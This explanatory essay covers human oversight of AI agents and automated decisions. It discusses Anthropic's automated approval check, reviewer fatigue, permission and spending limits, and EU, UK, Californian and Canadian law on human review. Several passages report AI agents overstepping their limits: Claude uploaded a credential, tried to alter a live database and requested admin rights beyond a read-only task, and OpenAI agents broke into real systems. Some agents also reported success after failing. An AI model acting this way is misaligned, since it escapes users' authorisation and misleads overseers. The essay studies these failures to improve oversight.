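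The check receives what the user wrote and the commands the agent proposes to run. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive justification could mislead it as it could mislead a person. It also doesn't receive the pages and files the agent has read, which makes it harder for text in them to influence both the agent and the check. Separate software screens that material and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attempt to redirect it.

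The chair order illustrates a drawback of this design. A check of this kind would receive the manager's authorisation for a purchase of up to £2,500 and the agent's pending order for chairs. Without the shop's page, it could not detect that the price left out tax. It guards against actions the user didn't authorise much better than against authorised actions based on wrong information.

It also makes mistakes about authorisation. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change to a program hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the program's shared history.

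Anthropic wrote in its design account that the check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. By August it had evidence that few people do, and it made the check the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. In October it announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

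Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask. By its own count, business users who adopted the automated check completed about 25% more code changes. The experiment with paid testers is still informative, because the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest design flaws to explain. The result would be more convincing if an independent group repeated the experiment with people working on their own projects.

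### Whether supervising an agent makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues think that people who use agents not only tire during long sessions but also gradually lose the skill to judge the work, as the colonoscopy doctors may have done, and get used to approving it by rules of thumb. When something unusual happens, they are out of practice and have lost track of what the agent is doing. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for failures as a system gets more reliable.

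Careless approvals add a risk particular to AI systems that developers train on people's reactions. If a developer counts each approval as a success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version would then be harder to supervise, and its users would approve even more readily.

The first steps of this argument have reasonable support. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic's experiment is also consistent with these steps. The evidence that people lose skills is thinner, and much of it comes from self-reports and tools other than agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight has mostly dealt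 with conventional AI. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop potential and offer no measurement of it.

They divide the remedies between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Builders could make people think before an important approval. The chair-buying agent might ask the manager to write down the total they expect before it shows its own, or ask which assumption the approval depends on. A manager who had to answer might well check the tax. Builders could also group related actions so a person can judge them together, and have software check anything that doesn't require judgement.

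Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt some of the remedies already described, such as planting errors, having people work regularly without AI and no longer rewarding sheer volume. Organisations could also schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and separate the person who approves an action from the person who benefits from it. They could track whether reviewers spend less time on each request while approving just as many. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that reviewers may learn to score well on the measure rather than review well.

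Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and the position paper doesn't test them on agents. Recording one's own answer first had mixed results in the medical experiments described earlier. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures. Some of these, such as breaks and audits, don't depend on how alert the reviewer is at the time.

They also question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for a person to judge, they argue, while an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan already under way, and its abilities change faster than people's habits can. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that people do adapt to some extent. We would need evidence on how many harmful actions those users stop to know whether they adapt enough.

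### Fewer requests, better chosen

If people stop reading requests after the first 50, a designer could send them only five. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people should intervene only in exceptional cases, and that a system that needs constant correction should be replaced or reconfigured. In his example, the driver of a self-parking car doesn't supervise each turn of the wheel but can pause the car when children approach. The car resumes parking once they have passed.

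Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, but a programmer may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans. A good plan can also lead to a harmful action several steps later.

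Asking users to approve fewer actions helps only if those actions include most of the harmful ones. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. A user who reviews all 1,000 and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones will stop between one and two. If rules select 50 actions for approval, including eight of the harmful ones, the user can do equally well by catching only 17% of those eight, and would stop about three by catching 40%. If the selection includes only three of the ten, the user would have to catch 45% of them to match the original result. An organisation that reduces the number of approval requests therefore also needs to check a sample of the actions that users weren't asked to approve.

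Like the advocates of automated checks, Mitchell and colleagues propose reserving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, rather than requesting approval for every action. They differ mainly in what they expect to happen between requests, when a person who hears nothing may stop following the agent altogether. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* summarises a 1999 flight simulation experiment that gives some reason for concern. People with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems that the aid failed to announce, while people without the aid missed 3%. A well-chosen request may get more careful attention than a routine one, but people may become less likely to notice a harmful action that triggers no request.

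### Limits that did not hold

Both approaches assume that an agent stays within the boundaries people set for it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents did more than users intended, such as uploading an engineer's access credential to an internal computing cluster and trying to change a live database.

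The OpenAI agents were working on a test of hacking ability, so that incident is a poor guide to how often an agent that buys furniture would leave its assigned systems. But it shows that even specialists can wrongly believe they have confined an agent. An office that believes its agent cannot reach the payroll system should have someone try to open it from the agent's account before the agent starts work, and again after any change to the network.

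### Controls that don't need approval at each step

An organisation can restrict an agent's **data sources**. The manager could limit the search to the catalogues of three approved suppliers, after somebody has checked once that their prices include tax. This would have prevented the mistake and would keep out most text from strangers, but the agent could miss a cheaper chair elsewhere. OpenAI similarly advises people to let its browser agent work without being logged in to their accounts where possible, and to give it specific instructions rather than telling it to deal with their email as it sees fit. The case for such limits is based on how language models handle text, and neither OpenAI nor the cyber-security agencies report a trial that measures how much harm the limits prevent.

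**Narrow permissions** limit the damage when an agent goes wrong. David C recommends a rule, taken from an online discussion between two programmers, that a model processing text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an agent reading a shop's website could fill a basket but not open the office's contracts.

The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrates the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent. For convenience, an organisation gives the agent wide access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, when the agent is installed. An intruder who gains control of one minor tool can then use all the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies want organisations to check an agent's permissions each time it uses them. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly distinguish between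 controlling what data an agent can reach and controlling what it may do at the moment of action.

A case at Anthropic shows the value of limiting an agent's permissions. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped it. If Claude's account had lacked the power to grant that role, nobody would have needed to depend on the check.

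However, people tend to widen permissions to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. For nearly all of them, the rule was broad enough to allow practically any command. Anthropic's automated mode now ignores such rules. An organisation that relies on narrow permissions has to make them convenient enough that users will keep them, or stop users from changing them.

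If an agent's actions are **reversible**, a person can correct its mistakes afterwards. Claude Code may edit files within a project without a check, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can restore them. The manager could have the agent reserve the chairs rather than buy them, and save the email as a draft. The joint guidance, as TinyFish quotes it, tells organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until methods of evaluating agents mature. But somebody has to notice a mistake while they can still undo it, and no one can retrieve confidential information once an agent has sent it to a stranger.

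**Limits on spending and scope** would have caught the mistake in the chair order without anyone having to notice it. A payment card with a £2,500 limit would have declined the £2,736 charge, whatever was in the agent's notes. The limit must apply to the total, since two payments of £1,368 would each have gone through. David C favours such fixed safeguards, which do not rely on a language model's judgement. They are easy to predict and test, but they prevent only the harm that somebody thought to limit, so the card would not have stopped the agent from buying 12 chairs of the wrong height.

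**Records of actions** help people learn what happened and sometimes reveal trouble early. David C suggests logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because a series of failed attempts may precede a successful one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log, because some agents have reported success after failing. The log must also be reliable. In the procurement example, the intruder's payments appear under the trusted agent's name, so they look legitimate to an auditor.

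Records are useful only if someone reads them, and a complete log of a long task can be as overwhelming as the approval requests it replaces. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering the agent as three separate practices. For the chair order, the office could keep the full log for an occasional audit and ask the manager for one approval, just before payment. If that request showed the shop's checkout page beside the agent's summary, the manager would see £2,736 on the page and £2,280 in the summary.

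## What laws require, and who answers when the person fails

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Buying furniture isn't a high-risk use, so an office in the EU may let its AI agent order chairs without anyone's approval.

A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent assessment under EU safety law, as most diagnostic software does. It can also be high-risk if its developer intends it for one of the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include selecting job applicants, deciding who receives public benefits and identifying people remotely by their faces. The haemorrhage software would normally qualify for the first reason, and the housing office's system for the second.

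### Duties at both ends under the AI Act

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Providers are responsible for training data, which under Article 10 must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

Article 26(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, but only to the extent that they control those data.

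A hospital that decides which scanners send images to its software clearly has some control over the input data. A housing office controls the income figures that its staff type in, but if the system fetches them from a national tax database, the office could argue that it doesn't control them. An office whose agent finds web pages by itself could argue the same, even though the office could have restricted the search to a few sites. Article 26 doesn't make clear whether being able to restrict the search counts as control. If it doesn't count, the duty applies to less of the input as systems gather more of their own data.

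The two standards also cover some errors better than others. A deployer that used annual income figures as Robodebt did might fail the test of relevance. Neither standard fits a mistyped payslip well, because the payslip is still relevant and representativeness describes a collection of data better than a single record. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful for such errors, because it requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. It would also apply to a scheme like Robodebt, whereas the AI Act probably would not, because its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

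For outputs, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable reviewers to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
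- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this list corresponds to the understanding and power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for oversight. Article 26(2) covers the employer's part by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Managers who forbid overrides, as some did in Polish job centres, would presumably put their organisation in breach of this rule. "Support" might include enough time for each case, but the article sets no limit on workload.

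Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A deployer could therefore appoint trained reviewers with full authority who still miss most errors. Other duties in Article 26 might reveal this, since deployers must monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. But the logs may not contain the correct answers, and without those an inspector can't tell how many errors the reviewers missed.

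Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The wrongful arrests described earlier all fall under law enforcement.

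When police in the EU search recorded footage with such a system, Article 26(10) also forbids them to base any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output. The rule resembles the Detroit settlement but doesn't specify what further evidence is enough.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

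| Systems | Date from which the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | No later than 2 August 2030 |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. So a private lender could use a credit-scoring system from 2026 for many years without having to meet these requirements.

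Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Providers therefore still have no official standard for what effective human oversight requires in practice.

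### A reviewer does not exempt the system

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a provider can't avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to a person. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which stays the same whether or not a person reviews the output. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, give the example of software that scores job applicants' CVs, which can be high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final choice.

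The Act exempts some systems with an Annex III purpose, but never those that profile people. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for a later assessment. A system that detects patterns must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. Human involvement can help a provider show that one of these conditions applies, but the provider can't claim an exemption merely by requiring someone to review the output.

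A small difference in what software does can determine whether it is performing a narrow procedural task. Data Protection Report (2026) describes the Commission's example of software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter has already listed the tasks and qualifications, the software may meet that description. If the software works out the necessary qualifications from a general description of the job, it does not. The recruiter might approve the finished text in both cases, but in the second the software has helped decide who can apply.

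The Commission's draft also treats several components as one system when they together influence a decision about someone. This includes AI agents that coordinate their actions. If one agent collects housing applicants' records, another scores them and a third drafts refusals, the provider could not present the agents as three harmless assistants.

These guidelines could still change. The consultation closed in July 2026, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500. The final version will not be strictly binding, but Simon and colleagues expect it to influence regulators.

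If the Commission keeps this position, a provider will not get a more favourable classification by adding a reviewer who does no real work. Article 22 of the GDPR gives organisations more reason to add such a reviewer.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Mondaq lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person may still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

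If a person takes a real part in the decision, it isn't solely automated and Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. An organisation can therefore avoid the restriction by adding a reviewer, so courts and regulators have to judge what the reviewer contributes. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that token involvement is not enough and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

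In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had shut drivers out of its app because software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found too little evidence that these reviews were much more than symbolic.

In the same year, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a case in which one company carried out the automated step and another made the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for the probability that a person will repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the proceedings as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it unfavourable information. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency explained its method only in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret.

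In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The National Law Review reports that the court rejected the argument of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that it only supplied a number and that lenders made the decisions.

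The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the CJEU relied on this finding and also wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, the credit agency would not have to explain its calculation under the rules on such decisions, and the bank might not know enough to explain it. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the duties under Article 22 can now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

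The ruling matters for human oversight because a person can formally make a decision that a score has already determined. The same reasoning might apply to a housing officer who refuses nearly everyone with a low score. But the court didn't set a numerical threshold for excessive reliance, and a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show whether the officer used any judgement. To find out, a regulator would have to check what information the officer had, how long they spent on it and what happened when it conflicted with the score.

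Article 22 may change, because the Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025 as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that national governments have agreed a negotiating position on the GDPR revision, but talks with the European Parliament have not begun.

### Britain, California and Canada

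The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, and ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act permits most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation informs the people concerned and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps stricter limits for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

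California's privacy regulator is more specific about what the person must do. Its rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody does this, the business must give people notice and access to information about the decision. It must also let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as a right to appeal to a qualified person who has the power to overturn the result.

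Firing someone counts as a significant decision under these rules. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader workplace bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. California enacted a separate law on firing in September 2026.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal agencies and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, an agency must rate its potential impact on a four-level scale. Systems at the lower two levels may make decisions without direct human involvement, but at the upper two, people must intervene at specified points and make the final decision.

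| Rules | Duties concerning inputs | Duties concerning decisions | If a person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Relevant and representative data, where the deployer controls them | People can understand, override and stop the system | Duties still apply |
| GDPR | Accurate personal data, with a right to correction | Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions | Article 22 doesn't apply if the involvement is real |
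| UK law | Accurate personal data, with a right to correction | Safeguards for solely automated decisions | These safeguards don't apply if the involvement is meaningful |
| California privacy rules | A right to correct personal data | Notice, access and a right to opt out or appeal | These rights don't apply if the person meets all three conditions |
| Canadian directive | Relevant, accurate and up-to-date data | A person makes the final decision at the upper two levels | Duties still apply |

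Article 22 and its counterparts in the UK and California mainly govern how an organisation reaches the final decision, and leave input data to general privacy law. Accurate personal data can still be unsuitable for a decision, as the data used in Robodebt were. The Canadian directive and the AI Act come closer to addressing this problem because both require relevant data.

A California law on health insurance, in force since January 2025, is unusual in setting detailed rules for both the inputs and the outputs of AI systems. When an insurer uses AI to judge whether care is medically necessary, the system must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny care on grounds of medical necessity, but the law doesn't specify how long the reviewer must spend on the patient's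 file.

### Enforcing awareness of a bias

The AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias, and it requires providers to enable awareness of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what this duty requires and doubt that regulators can readily enforce it. The duty falls on the provider, but many causes of the bias lie in the reviewer's workplace. Even a provider that writes a clear warning may be unable to stop a deployer from giving reviewers 15 seconds per case.

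Breaches would also be difficult to prove. A physician who follows a wrong recommendation may have trusted the system too much, or may have weighed the evidence carefully and made the same mistake. Even if an inspector could show that the physician deferred too readily, the physician might still have been aware of automation bias, as the AI-trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues may have been.

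A provider could argue that an on-screen warning and a page in the manual fulfil the duty. Training requirements may not achieve more, because since the Omnibus, according to Legal 500, organisations must take measures to support their employees' knowledge of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should require awareness of automation bias or regulate the risk of that bias directly. They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. A standard could require a provider to test its display on people who resemble the intended reviewers and report how often participants follow planted errors. It would be easier for an inspector to check whether the provider had done this than to establish what a reviewer was aware of. The test wouldn't show how reviewers behave under a particular employer,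 so deployers would need a similar duty.

### Whether oversight rules justify bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies assign to them. The policies may therefore do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems.

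Suppose a housing agency wants to buy software that often underestimates the needs of disabled applicants. When critics object, the agency replies that an officer will make every final decision. If this satisfies the critics, the agency buys software that it could not have defended on its own merits. If the officers then fail to correct the underestimates, disabled applicants are worse off than if the law had not let the agency justify the purchase by promising human review. Green also argues that oversight policies shift responsibility for the harm from agencies and developers to the employees who use the software.

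He proposes institutional oversight before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using one for this kind of decision at all, and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. A promise that someone will check the outputs would not be enough. The public and its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

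Like Green's plan, the Canadian directive requires an impact assessment before use, but an agency can comply without showing that the person who makes the final decision improves the results. Green's rule covers algorithms that government agencies use, but the same principle would have required comparing clinicians with and without Brainomix before the FDA cleared it.

His plan would also delay good systems. If a benefits tool could prevent 100 wrongful refusals a month, a six-month approval process would leave 600 eligible people without benefits for a time. The plan requires more evidence for the new arrangement than agencies usually have for the unaided human decisions it would replace. Agencies would also need to repeat the tests, at further expense, whenever the developer changed the system substantially.

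These costs are easiest to justify where errors are serious and hard to reverse. For a tool that sorts routine letters, a small trial and regular checks would probably be enough. Green's criticism is strongest against agencies that present a human reviewer as their main safeguard but have no evidence of what errors that reviewer catches.

### The person who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, a human operator who had only limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

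One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Operators misunderstood the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. But the control room's designers had given them a misleading picture of the reactor.

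Elish also discusses the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually with unreliable readings. They put the aircraft into a stall from which it didn't recover. Public accounts emphasised pilot error, but Elish points out that automation had left pilots with less practice for this situation.

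The Uber crash described earlier had a similar legal outcome. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board had found that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone, but also that Uber contributed by supervising its operators inadequately and failing to address automation complacency.

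Elish's idea can apply even when the operator is at fault. The Uber operator should have been watching the road, but punishing her does little to change a job in which the next operator must also watch a car that rarely needs intervention.

The AI Act avoids part of this problem by placing its duties on organisations. Providers and deployers that breach the duties described above can face fines of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. But the Act doesn't protect reviewers from discipline at work or prosecution under national law. Article 26(2) could make their position worse, because a deployer that has documented a reviewer's training and authority can use that record to argue that a missed error was the reviewer's fault.

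Product liability law offers another way to hold the organisation responsible. A revised EU directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. That could help a patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software, although lawyers may still dispute whether a missed haemorrhage resulted from a defect or from the radiologist's mistake. It offers little to a family that loses housing support, because the directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not a wrongful refusal by itself. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

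### Responsibility against explanation

Investigators could assign blame more accurately if they could always determine what the person and the system each contributed. Chiodo and colleagues describe a trade-off between responsibility and explanation that makes those contributions difficult to determine.

If a clerk can only approve or reject an AI system's finished decision to refuse someone housing support, they contribute so little that it may be unfair to hold them responsible for the refusal, even though their part is easy to identify. There is more reason to hold a clerk responsible if they answered 20 questions while the system was working on the decision, but then it is harder to explain which answers led to the refusal.

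Chiodo and colleagues warn that the law may turn people into scapegoats if it doesn't distinguish between such arrangements. They show that UK and EU law focuses on certain forms of human involvement, which may not produce the results lawmakers want.

The trade-off may be less rigid in practice than they suggest. If the office keeps the exact version of its system, investigators can rerun the case 20 times, changing one of the 20 answers each time, and may find a single answer that decided the outcome. If two answers together caused the harm, they may have to test up to 190 pairs. But changing an early answer might lead the system to ask a question the clerk never answered, and investigators would then have to guess the rest of the exchange.

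A legislator could also avoid the problem by making the organisation liable for the combined result of the clerk's and the software's work. An applicant would then not have to show which was at fault. The office would still want an explanation to prevent further errors, but compensation would no longer depend on finding one.

### Review as a way to object

Human review can have value even when it catches few errors by itself, because it lets people contest decisions. An applicant who thinks an income figure is wrong can send a payslip to someone with the power to reopen the case. The payslip is information that neither the system nor the first reviewer had. Someone also has to listen to the applicant's reasons and respond, which many people value apart from the accuracy of the result.

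EU law supports this role by entitling people to information about decisions that affect them. Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, deployers must tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2025 judgment about another credit assessment, the CJEU held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Without this information, applicants may not know which figure to challenge.

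But appeals reach only some of the errors. Suppose 30 of the housing system's 48 errors are wrongful refusals and 18 are wrongful approvals. If ten of the 30 people appeal and the officer corrects eight of their cases, 22 people still wrongly go without support, and nobody is likely to appeal against the 18 approvals. Those who appeal may also be the applicants with the most time, confidence or help. A right to contest decisions is therefore a poor substitute for preventing errors. It does answer part of Green's criticism, since removing every reviewer who performs badly on average could also remove the person who hears an applicant's objection.

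### Regulating the person and the machine together

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that a person and a machine working together form a new system, which can have weaknesses that neither has alone, and that the law should regulate this combined system. The paper says lawmakers often assume that the two will simply combine their strengths.

An organisation may involve a person in an AI system's decisions to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or accept responsibility for it. The person may also be there to slow the process down or help others use the system. Laws often don't specify which of these roles the person must fill, so an organisation can appoint one person and imply that he or she fills them all.

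Different purposes require different working conditions. A person who corrects errors needs independent information and enough time to use it. A person who handles objections needs to hear from the applicant and to have the power to change the result, but doesn't have to read every case. If the purpose is to have someone accept responsibility, it may be fairer to choose the manager who bought the system than the employee who operates it.

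Crootof and her co-authors draw on fields where regulators have long considered people and machines together, such as railways, nuclear power and medical devices. Rules in these fields can cover the equipment, the layout of its controls, and operators' training and working hours. The AI Act contains parts of this approach but divides them between the provider, which designs the system, and the deployer, which organises the work. Neither of the Act's two main articles on oversight requires anyone to measure how well the person and the system perform together.

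A regulator could limit the number of errors that remain after review without prescribing how to meet the limit. If the limit for the housing office were 25 errors in 1,000 applications, the original arrangement, which leaves about 29, would fail. The office could meet the limit by correcting half of the faulty income figures before the system used them, which would leave about 23 errors, or by having its reviewer concentrate on the 200 least certain cases, which would leave about 22.

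Such a limit requires someone to establish the correct answer for a sample of cases, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. The regulator also has to work out who failed when an office exceeds the limit. If only one of 50 offices using the same software exceeds it, the likely cause is that office's staffing or data. If most of them do, the regulator has good reason to investigate the software provider first.
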